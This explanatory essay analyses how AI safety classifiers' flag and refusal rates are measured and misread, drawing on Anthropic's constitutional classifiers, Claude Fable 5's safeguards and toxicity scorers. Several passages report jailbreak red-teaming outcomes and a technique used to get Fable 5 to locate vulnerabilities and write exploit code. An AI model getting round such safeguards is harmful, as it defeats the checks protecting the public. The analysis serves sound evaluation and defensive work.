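Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations to measure how much it would affect users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. In its post, Anthropic computed a separate error bar for each refusal rate and called the increase not statistically significant. But classifiers of this kind can only add refusals to those the chatbot makes on its own. If both systems processed the same conversations and the chatbot behaved the same way each time, then all 19 extra refusals came from the classifiers, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.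 Under those assumptions, a small increase is well established, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

### The successor, and what counts as a flag in a cascade

In January 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper and apparently more robust system, and Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three predecessors. They counted an attack as successful if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

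| System | Relative computing cost | Successful attacks / attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production version costs about one fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. The evidence that it is also harder to beat is weaker than it looks in the table. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, higher than the last generation's 0.019. That range is too narrow because it assumes the attempts were independent, but each red-teamer made many. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

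Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which measured the refusals added by a system for chemical weapons only, in 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the last-generation design and ran it on production traffic, where it refused 0.073%. The new system's rate is about 32% lower than that, and two of the three older systems refused less than the new one does. These figures also come from different periods and chatbots, so differences in traffic may explain part of any gap.

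The production version is a cascade. A probe on the chatbot's internal activations scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the system runs a separate classifier that needs more compute and takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The system refuses only if this combined score is too high.

In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so the flag rate again depends on whether one counts escalations or refusals.

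First-stage escalations and final refusals can also move in opposite directions. The earlier two-stage cascade escalated about 10% of traffic and refused 0.036%. In the production version, the escalation rate fell by almost half, while the refusal rate rose by more than a third.

A cascade's overall rates are the products of its stages' rates. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, recall for the whole system is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first doesn't escalate, so developers set the first stage's threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of the earlier cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of examples in their red-teaming data. The resulting false alarms do little harm, because a user whose harmless request is escalated normally still gets an answer.

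Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's and the separate classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that average on the test set itself, which normally makes results look too good. The effect is probably small here, since equal weights performed almost as well.

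### The same number as a cost and as a measure of harm

Both research papers treat refusals on production traffic as false positives. Sharma and colleagues call the 1.74% a false-positive rate, and Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", although the paper measured it on all production traffic. This is a reasonable approximation because nearly all traffic is harmless. The false-positive rate therefore can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%, and it is lower if some refusals were correct.

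If a safety dashboard showed the same 0.05% as a measure of attempted misuse, the figure would mean only that the system caught harm in at most one exchange in 2,000.

The refusal rate dropped from 44% with the prototype to 1.74% with the improved version. Sharma and colleagues report this as a fix to a safeguard that had been refusing far too many innocent users. A dashboard that counted refusals as attempted misuse would show the same change as a 96% fall in the rate of attempts.

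A product team may read a lower flag rate as fewer false alarms, and a safety team may read it as less harm. Both want the rate to fall, so neither has an obvious reason to question a drop caused by a higher threshold. They would need a recall figure from a labelled test to see how much more harmful content the classifier misses at that threshold.

### Self-assessment and the problem of the reference

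Labelling takes skilled people a long time, so developers often use a stronger classifier as the reference. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* to test a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory.

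On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. The gap is encouraging because the missed conversations were concentrated among less serious cases.

Neither figure is strictly recall, because the stronger classifier, used as the reference, also makes mistakes. Suppose a test contains 1,000 truly harmful conversations, and the reference flags 900 of them plus 300 harmless ones. A second classifier that flags 78% of these 1,200 conversations leaves 264 unflagged. If all 264 are harmless, the second classifier has caught all 900 harmful conversations that the reference flagged, and may also have caught the 100 that the reference missed. If all 264 are harmful, it has caught only 636 of the 900. With 78% agreement, true recall could therefore be anywhere from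 about 64% to 100%.

The false-positive rate has a similar problem if the harmless labels also come from the reference. Whenever the second classifier correctly flags a harmful conversation that the reference missed, the test counts it as a false positive. This probably happens in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

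Shared mistakes are harder to find. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview wrote the examples from which Claude learned to assess itself. Later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. If Mythos Preview fails to recognise some kind of harm, Claude will tend to miss it too. A reference with the same weakness would then agree with Claude on the cases that both get wrong, so the test would not count them as errors.

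The account also describes a test of four model sizes. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. A company that replaced a small monitor with a large one at the same false-positive rate could therefore catch about six times as much harm. If harm is rare, the flag rate would stay close to 1% with either monitor.

Labelling mistakes matter most when a classifier's error rates are very low. To check the labels in its benchmark, *Safety-Flag* had two other models relabel 150 items, half of them harmful. Their chance-corrected agreement with the existing labels was 0.89 and 0.87, which means each disputed about 6% of the labels. Such a benchmark can show that one moderator raises false alarms on 10% of harmless items and another on 85%, but it can't measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because wrong labels could easily outnumber real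 false alarms.

### How well guard models' scores are calibrated

Guard models are language models trained to judge whether prompts or replies are safe. Their developers can publish scores as well as verdicts. If those scores were well-calibrated probabilities, a monitor could add them up to estimate how much harm there is, without any threshold.

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping a model's verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. According to *Safety-Flag*, an early audit, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), covered nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found them overconfident.

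In 2026, *Safety-Flag* tested general-purpose models and guard models on the same seven benchmarks, using about 200 items from each. Calibration error ranged from 0.127 to 0.368 among the five general-purpose models in its main ranking, so the worst-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 37 percentage points. The guard models were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm when the content fell outside their documented categories.

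A model with a low average calibration error can still moderate poorly. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of those five models but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest, missed only 8% but wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items. Its calibration error was just 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, so its scores would have looked well calibrated on a test with mostly harmful items. At these error rates, on the same half-harmful content, OLMo would flag about 28% of items and Llama about 89%.

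A different kind of model can improve calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that hides words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The guard then chooses the label that gave the better predictions. Across seven benchmarks not used for training, its calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard.

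Lek and colleagues turn that comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. That assumption may suit a benchmark with similar numbers of each, but it greatly overstates the probability of harm in real traffic. Suppose a score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, is exactly right when half the texts are harmful. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 to 999, and the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%. A developer who added up unadjusted scores would overestimate the number of harmful conversations at that score by a factor of about 100. *Safety-Flag* also uses balanced sets, so its calibration figures have the same limitation. A developer can correct for this only with an estimate of prevalence from another source.

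### What carries over to real traffic

Precision measured in a test doesn't carry over to real traffic if harm is more common in the test. In its account of its nuclear safeguards, Anthropic reports that a classifier caught 94.8% of nuclear-weapons queries in a synthetic test with no false alarms, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test items were harmful. Every flag in the test was correct, but if one real conversation in 100,000 concerned nuclear weapons, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false flags for each true one. As with Tuzhykov's payment-fraud messages, finding no false alarms in a small test doesn't rule out such a rate.

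Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a test to real traffic if the test cases are like the real ones. Cunningham and colleagues' results provide a check for harmless traffic. They set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. In production, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. Even if every production refusal was a false alarm, the WildChat test overstated both systems' false-positive rates, and it overstated the exchange classifier's by much more.

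The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false alarms more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

The resemblance is harder to check for harmful traffic, because nobody has a representative sample of real attempts. Test sets contain what the testers thought of, and their choice of prompts has a large effect on the results. Attacks on versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers succeeded 14% of the time on the red team's prompts and 86% of the time on the synthetic chemical-weapons prompts. Sharma and colleagues had removed synthetic prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, while many of the red team's prompts had changed the question so much that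 the answer was no longer harmful. Real users who want help with a weapon may ask other questions in plainer language, and recall on their prompts could be higher or lower than in either test.

A fixed set of prompts also can't show how people change their approach when a classifier stops them. After the chemical-weapons classifiers had stopped about 95% of synthetic attacks, Anthropic invited the public to try to beat a version of the system in February 2025. No one beat it in the first five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had got past all eight levels, one of them using the same method on every level.

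Self-assessment has the same weakness when attackers can see its verdicts. According to 凤凰网, when Anthropic used it in a test to block attacks immediately, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what had triggered a block and try again. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where users get no such feedback. Moving the same classifier from background monitoring to blocking could greatly reduce its recall, even at the same threshold, and the flag rate might fall as attackers learned to avoid it.

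## Re-scoring studies: the same content under different settings

Labelling is expensive, and a company may only want to know whether a change to its classifier moved the flag rate. It can find out without labels by scoring one fixed set of conversations twice, before and after the change. The change may be to the threshold, the version, the prompt or the whole classifier. Because the conversations are the same both times, the prevalence is too, and the flag-rate equation gives

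*q*₂ − *q*₁ = *p* · (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (1 − *p*) · (*f*₂ − *f*₁)

where 1 marks the old setting and 2 the new one. Users' behaviour can't contribute to this difference, so every flag gained or lost comes from the instrument. Without labels, however, nobody can tell how much of the difference is lost recall and how much is fewer false alarms.

### One set of comments, many flag rates

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran seven language models and seven smaller classifiers over comments from news sites. The full set holds 1.25 million comments, and the costlier models scored a sample of about 61,000. Crowd workers had already rated every comment. If a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters called it toxic, the prevalence is 7.6%. The flag rates at each system's usual setting were very different:

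| Classifier and cutoff | Flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, score of 0.6 | 3.8% | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| CardiffNLP offensive, 0.5 | 15.5% | 77.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, "toxic" or worse | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, "toxic" or worse (sample) | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| IMSYPP, any class but "acceptable" | 37.3% | 88.1% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability above 0.5 | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% |

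Qwen flagged 15 times as many comments as Detoxify. Haiku flagged more comments than the CardiffNLP classifier but found fewer of the toxic ones, so a higher flag rate didn't always mean that a classifier caught more toxic comments.

The cutoff alone can produce differences this large. Haiku chose among four answers, from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Counting only "very toxic" as a flag cuts its flag rate from 22.3% to 0.9% and its recall from 65% to 6%, even though the model's answers are the same. Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. Adding sixteen labelled examples raised Haiku's flag rate on the sample from 22.2% to 26.3%, and telling it that addressing somebody directly isn't in itself toxic lowered the rate to 20.4%. Context had a larger effect than these prompt changes. Haiku flagged 22.4% of replies when given only the reply and 30.9% when also given the comment it answered.

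Yue and Vance then moved the cutoffs so that every system flagged about as many comments as the crowd called toxic. (Haiku and Sonnet rated comments from 0 to 100 for this test.) Recall still ranged from 18% to 73%. The weakest system did poorly partly because it was built to find hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity, and the strongest did well partly because its training data included these raters' labels. But recall also varied among the seven language models, from 28% to 38%.

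Equal flag rates did settle one disagreement between Detoxify and IMSYPP. An earlier study of online conversations had used both to check whether larger comment sections are more toxic. At their usual cutoffs, the share of comments Detoxify flags rises by 0.15 percentage points each time a comment section doubles in size, and the share IMSYPP flags rises by 1.58 points. When both flag 7.6% of comments overall, the increases are 0.32 and 0.34 points, so the tenfold gap came almost entirely from the cutoffs. The crowd's own labels give an increase of 0.32 points.

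Even at equal flag rates, all seven language models tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, each model was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag those with at least four second-person words as those with none. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so toxicity rises with depth in Haiku's results but falls slightly in the crowd's labels. Matching the flag rates removed about two thirds of Haiku's distortion on the sample, though most of that reduction came from switching to a 0–100 rating.

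When Yue and Vance relabelled the sample with identical settings, Haiku changed its verdict on 2.4% of comments and Sonnet on 2.5%, or about 1,500 comments each. The overall flag rates stayed at 22.3% and 27.1% because about as many comments gained a flag as lost one. A re-scoring study of a language model therefore needs a repeat run at the old setting to measure how many flags change by chance. The net change in flags is a safer guide to a new setting's effect than the number of changed verdicts, and a single comment losing its flag doesn't show that the setting had an effect.

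Commercial services disagree in the same way. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent identical text to five of them in 2024. One test set held 50,000 comments from the same news-site archive, half of them toxic. The reported error rates imply that Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged about 41% of that set, while Google's own Natural Language API flagged about 78%. Amazon's service flagged almost exactly half, matching the true share only because its misses (8.1%) and false alarms (7.5%) nearly cancelled out. A second round of tests a few months later gave consistent results, so the services' behaviour seems to have been stable over that period, though it isn't always.

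### The Perspective API re-scoring study

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues tested what happens when a scoring service changes without notice. They took RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic replies. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them with Perspective in February 2023 and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic in both sets.

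The number of toxic openings dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction, though its counts give 46%. The flag rate fell from 22% to 12% on exactly the same text. About 10,000 openings lost their toxic label and only 232 gained one. Chance changes like those Yue and Vance found would go both ways about equally, so a ratio of more than 40 to 1 points to a real change in the classifier. Full sentences shifted even more at the top of the scale. The collection had been built with 25,000 sentences scoring 0.75 or higher, and about 5,200 still scored that high.

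The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had asked 37 models to continue some of these openings and had scored each model's replies with Perspective when that model joined. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the stored replies in April 2023, less than six months after HELM launched. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

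A method for making models less toxic appeared to improve in the same way. Its worst-case toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the researchers re-scored its published outputs a few months after a conference had accepted the paper. Anyone who compared a new method's current scores with the old published figure would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from changes in Perspective's scoring.

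Jigsaw retrained the classifier partly to correct biases, and many of the lost flags may have been false alarms. Re-scoring can't show whether the later version is more or less accurate, because it compares the two versions only with each other. To catch such changes early, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that benchmark maintainers re-score whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, all the older results need re-scoring too.

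That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw never let users pin a version, so researchers couldn't return to the 2020 classifier even while the service was running. After the shutdown, they won't be able to check old scores or produce new ones. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. They also warn of the same risk with OpenAI's moderation service, where the model behind the "latest" label may change.

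### Splitting a change in a parallel run

A company that owns its classifier can avoid this problem with a parallel run, in which the old and new classifiers score the same live traffic for an overlap period. Only one of them needs to act on its flags. The company then has three counts: the old classifier's flags before the change, the old classifier's flags today, and the new classifier's flags today. Together they split the change in two:

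total change = (new flags today − old flags today) + (old flags today − old flags before)

The middle count is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels and the equation always holds. The first bracket, the instrument part, compares two classifiers on the same traffic. The second, the traffic part, compares two sets of traffic under the same classifier. If the volume of traffic also changes, the company should use flag rates instead of counts.

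Suppose the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a month moves from setting A to the stricter setting B just as harm doubles.

| | Harmful conversations | Flags at A | Flags at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 10,000 | 108,900 | 26,980 |
| This month | 20,000 | 117,800 | 33,960 |

The company's published count falls from 108,900 to 33,960, a drop of 74,940. A parallel run with the old threshold on the new traffic gives 117,800 flags. The new threshold therefore lowered the count by 83,840 (117,800 − 33,960), which is more than the whole drop because the change in traffic raised the count by 8,900 (117,800 − 108,900).

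If A's error rates are known and steady, the traffic part also gives the increase in harmful conversations. Each extra harmful conversation replaces a harmless one, which raises the expected number of flags by *t* − *f*, or 0.89. Dividing 8,900 by 0.89 gives 10,000 more harmful conversations.

The split depends on which classifier measures the change in traffic. If the company has stored last month's conversations, it can run B over them and get 26,980 flags. The traffic part is 33,960 − 26,980 = +6,980, and the instrument part is 26,980 − 108,900 = −81,920. The total is the same, but 1,920 flags move from one part to the other because A and B respond differently to the extra harm. Both splits are correct, so a company should state which one it used. The backward version has an advantage when the new setting is more precise, because the same rise in harm then produces a larger relative rise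 in flags, which is harder to mistake for a small drift in false alarms.

A parallel run also reduces the labelling needed, because the instrument part comes only from conversations on which the two settings disagree. A flags 83,840 conversations that B lets through, of which 4,000 are harmful. If reviewers labelled a random 1,000 of these 83,840, they would expect to find about 48 harmful ones. From that, they could estimate that the change lets through roughly 2,900 to 5,200 more harmful conversations a month. The sample would not help them find the 2,000 harmful conversations that both settings miss.

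Running two classifiers on everything costs money, so a company may run the old one on a random sample. If it sampled 100,000 of the month's conversations, the estimate of 117,800 would have a margin of error of about 6,700. The instrument part is more than ten times as large as that margin, so the error hardly matters there. But the traffic part could be anywhere from about 2,200 to 15,600, so the company could tell that flags had risen but not by how much.

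### When the old classifier's error rates move

The traffic part measures a change in harm only while the old classifier makes errors at the same rates as before. If Δ stands for the change from last month to this month, and *p*, *t* and *f* without it are last month's values, the traffic part is

Δ*p* · (*t* − *f*) + (*p* + Δ*p*) · Δ*t* + (1 − *p* − Δ*p*) · Δ*f*

Only the first term comes purely from a change in prevalence. The last one is the most dangerous, because its multiplier is close to 1 when harm is rare. All four of these months follow the same starting month, in which A raised 108,900 flags:

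| This month | Harmful conversations | A's recall | A's false-positive rate | Traffic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates steady | 20,000 | 90% | 1% | +8,900 |
| Harmful users find evasive wording | 20,000 | 45% | 1% | −100 |
| Harmless traffic looks less suspicious | 20,000 | 90% | 0.9% | −1,080 |
| Harmless traffic looks more suspicious | 10,000 | 90% | 1.09% | +8,991 |

In the second and third months, harm has doubled, and the traffic part is slightly negative. In the fourth, harm hasn't changed, but the traffic part is almost what it would be if harm had doubled.

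Real classifiers' error rates vary much more than this between kinds of text. In Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 tests, Perspective's false-positive rate was 1.2% on one dataset and 42.3% on another. The datasets define hate speech differently, which probably explains some of the gap, but topic has an effect even within a single dataset. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so at least 185 of the flags were false. A news event that prompted more harmless discussion of Jewish people would raise that service's flag count even if hatred did not increase.

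Changes in language can have the opposite effect. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If a platform with a typical cutoff gained many Hindi speakers, Perspective would miss much of the new abuse, and its overall recall would drop.

Changing only the pronouns in a text can alter a classifier's flag rate. Yue and Vance kept the classifier fixed and replaced "you" with "they", along with similar substitutions, in every sampled comment that contained a second-person word. Haiku's false-positive rate dropped from 18.8% to 15.8% and its recall from 65.0% to 60.7%. Its flag rate therefore fell by about three percentage points, and splitting the change into parts would attribute all of it to traffic. The result suggests that a classifier can be sensitive to style, though nobody checked whether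 people would still have given the edited comments the same labels.

A control set can't detect these shifts because it is fixed and doesn't contain this month's slang, topics or evasions. If its scores stay the same every month, that shows only that the classifier hasn't changed. A company can calculate the traffic part separately for each language, topic and type of customer. A rise confined to one fast-growing language probably reflects the mix of users, while a rise in every group is harder to explain that way. Evasion is still hard to see because it lowers the old classifier's count and leaves no flags to examine. If the new classifier recognises the evasive wording, conversations that only it flags will become more common during the overlap, so some of those are worth labelling too. The formulas that correct flag counts for error rates depend on the same assumption.

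The new classifier may also change the traffic it measures. Once it starts blocking, some users give up and others rephrase and try again, so one person's attempt may become five conversations. The old classifier then scores conversations that would not have happened without the switch. One precaution is to run both classifiers before and after the switch, with the new one scoring but not blocking at first. If the traffic part jumps on the day blocking begins, users' reactions are a likely cause.

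### What a company has to keep

The data needed to re-score last month's traffic depends on what changed. For a new threshold on the same classifier, stored scores are enough. A new classifier needs the conversations, which the company may have deleted to protect users' privacy. A probe needs the chatbot's internal activations, so if the company has also replaced the chatbot, it must either have saved the activations or run the old chatbot over the text again. Running the old and new classifiers in parallel avoids most of this storage, but the company has to plan this before retiring the old classifier.

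Keeping only flagged conversations can be worse than keeping none, because re-scoring them can reveal lost flags but never gained ones. Any change will therefore seem to reduce the flag rate. Companies still have good reasons to store flagged conversations for longer than others, since reviewers and investigators need them. In Haiku's repeat run, about 1.2% of all comments lost a flag and a similar number gained one. Someone who had kept only the flagged comments would have seen about 5% of the flags disappear, even though the model, prompt and text were the same.

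## Deployed systems: flag rates before and after classifier changes

A company can change a live service's classifier while the service's users, prices and rules are also changing. Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the model's classifiers after its June 2026 launch and published some figures along the way.

### The launch figure and the safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. On launch day, Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions, based on early data that presumably came from testers and early customers.

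The launch figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's earlier production classifiers refused. If sessions averaged 20 requests and the classifiers flagged one request in 400 at random, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback. Real flags cluster because someone studying for a biology exam asks many biology questions, so the true rate per request could be quite different from one in 400.

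The average also hid large differences between subjects. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. The company was no longer sure that blocking the narrow set was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

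Anthropic made its safety margin for cybersecurity much larger than at any earlier launch. Besides catching borderline harm, a wide margin helps protect against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier's boundary, so with a wide margin the requests that slip through are ones that were probably harmless anyway. This protection comes with some false alarms, and a company that narrows the margin loses part of it even if recall on ordinary harmful requests stays the same.

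### Suspension and redeployment

The public series of Fable 5 flags ends after three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same.

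Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new cyber classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Anyone who used flags to measure attempted misuse would have mistaken these extra flags for a rise in attempted cyberattacks.

The mix of users may also have changed. At launch, subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost. After the redeployment, most could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. People who pay for each use probably do different work from people trying out a new model, so a comparison of flag rates in June and late July would reflect both the new classifier and any change in users.

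What counts as a fallback also changed. At first, Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness, without telling users, on requests it classed as frontier AI development. After an outcry, it apologised and made these interventions visible, so that these requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 like other flagged requests. The number of fallbacks could therefore rise even if the classifier flagged the same requests as before.

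### Outside tests of harmless questions

Outsiders can't see Anthropic's traffic, but they can send Fable 5 harmless questions and count how many it blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* did this, apparently before the August biology update, with 120 questions from MMLU, a public set of exam-style multiple-choice questions. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The control, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

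| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Anthropic's classifiers plainly blocked a lot of ordinary coursework, including a question about natural selection in giraffes and another about which human senses detect chemicals. The evidence that they blocked school biology more often than virology is weaker, because with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

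The test's overall rate, 43 of 120 (36%), depends on the choice of subjects and is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it is compatible with Anthropic's launch figure. In biology, chemistry and medicine, excluding virology, Fable 5 blocked 32 of 45 questions (71%). If it blocked 71% of sessions on such subjects and no other sessions, those subjects could make up 7% of all sessions before the overall rate reached 5%.

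The computer-security result doesn't mean that the cyber classifier rarely made mistakes. The questions tested textbook knowledge, which Anthropic lists as a benign use that the classifier isn't meant to block. After the redeployment, users encountered false alarms while writing and debugging code, which the multiple-choice questions didn't test.

According to the study, its rates apply only to the time of testing, because Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Asking the same 120 questions after an update would be a small re-scoring study that could show whether false alarms had fallen. It could not show whether the classifier had started to miss more harmful requests, because the set contains none.

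Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* says that a score is a moving target if the classifiers are on, and describes a model the public can't use if they are off. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 17.1% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4%. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 got zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, whereas an Opus model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the gain may therefore come from how flagged tasks were handled and not from a more capable model.

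### The August biology update

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

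Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends.

That phrase is the only information in the announcement about missed harm, and it doesn't give a miss rate. Anthropic was more specific about cybersecurity at launch, when it reported that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Similar results for the old and new biology classifiers on the same requests would have shown whether the update reduced recall.

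The news headline *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) suggests a higher threshold, while Anthropic describes a classifier that has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Both descriptions fit the change, since Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests pass, and the retraining may have made up for any recall lost that way.

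Most of the lost flags were probably false alarms. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and the outside test found that it refused school questions. If the new classifier still catches everything harmful or dual-use that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now allows. If those count as false alarms, the launch classifier's precision was at most 15%.

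A serious loss of recall could still go unnoticed in the "about 85%" figure. Suppose the old classifier produced 10,000 biology fallbacks a month, 100 of them on harmful requests. If the new classifier missed half of those 100, the extra 50 lost flags would change the total by only half a percentage point, which is too little to detect in an approximate figure.

The 85% drop reported in August covered all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic later wrote in its Fable 5.1 announcement that the classifier fires 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the old fallbacks were on elementary questions, or if flags on other biology requests fell by a similar proportion. If elementary questions had caused 70% of the fallbacks and nothing else had changed, the total would have dropped by only about 60%. The later wording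 may just be a loose summary, but a reader could easily mistake the August figure for a false-positive rate measured on labelled questions.

The effect on a product's total fallbacks depends on what share of them concerned biology. If biology accounted for 80% of fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by 68%. If it accounted for 10%, as it might in a coding tool, the total would fall by only 8.5%. The same classifier update can therefore be mistaken for a large drop in misuse on a general chatbot while barely changing the total on a developer platform.

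### Separating the update from changes in use

Anthropic's figure comes from its own testing. If that testing ran the old and new classifiers on the same requests, a change in users can't explain the drop. An outsider with only monthly fallback totals couldn't rule out such a change. School holidays cut the number of biology questions, and people whose requests keep falling back may stop asking.

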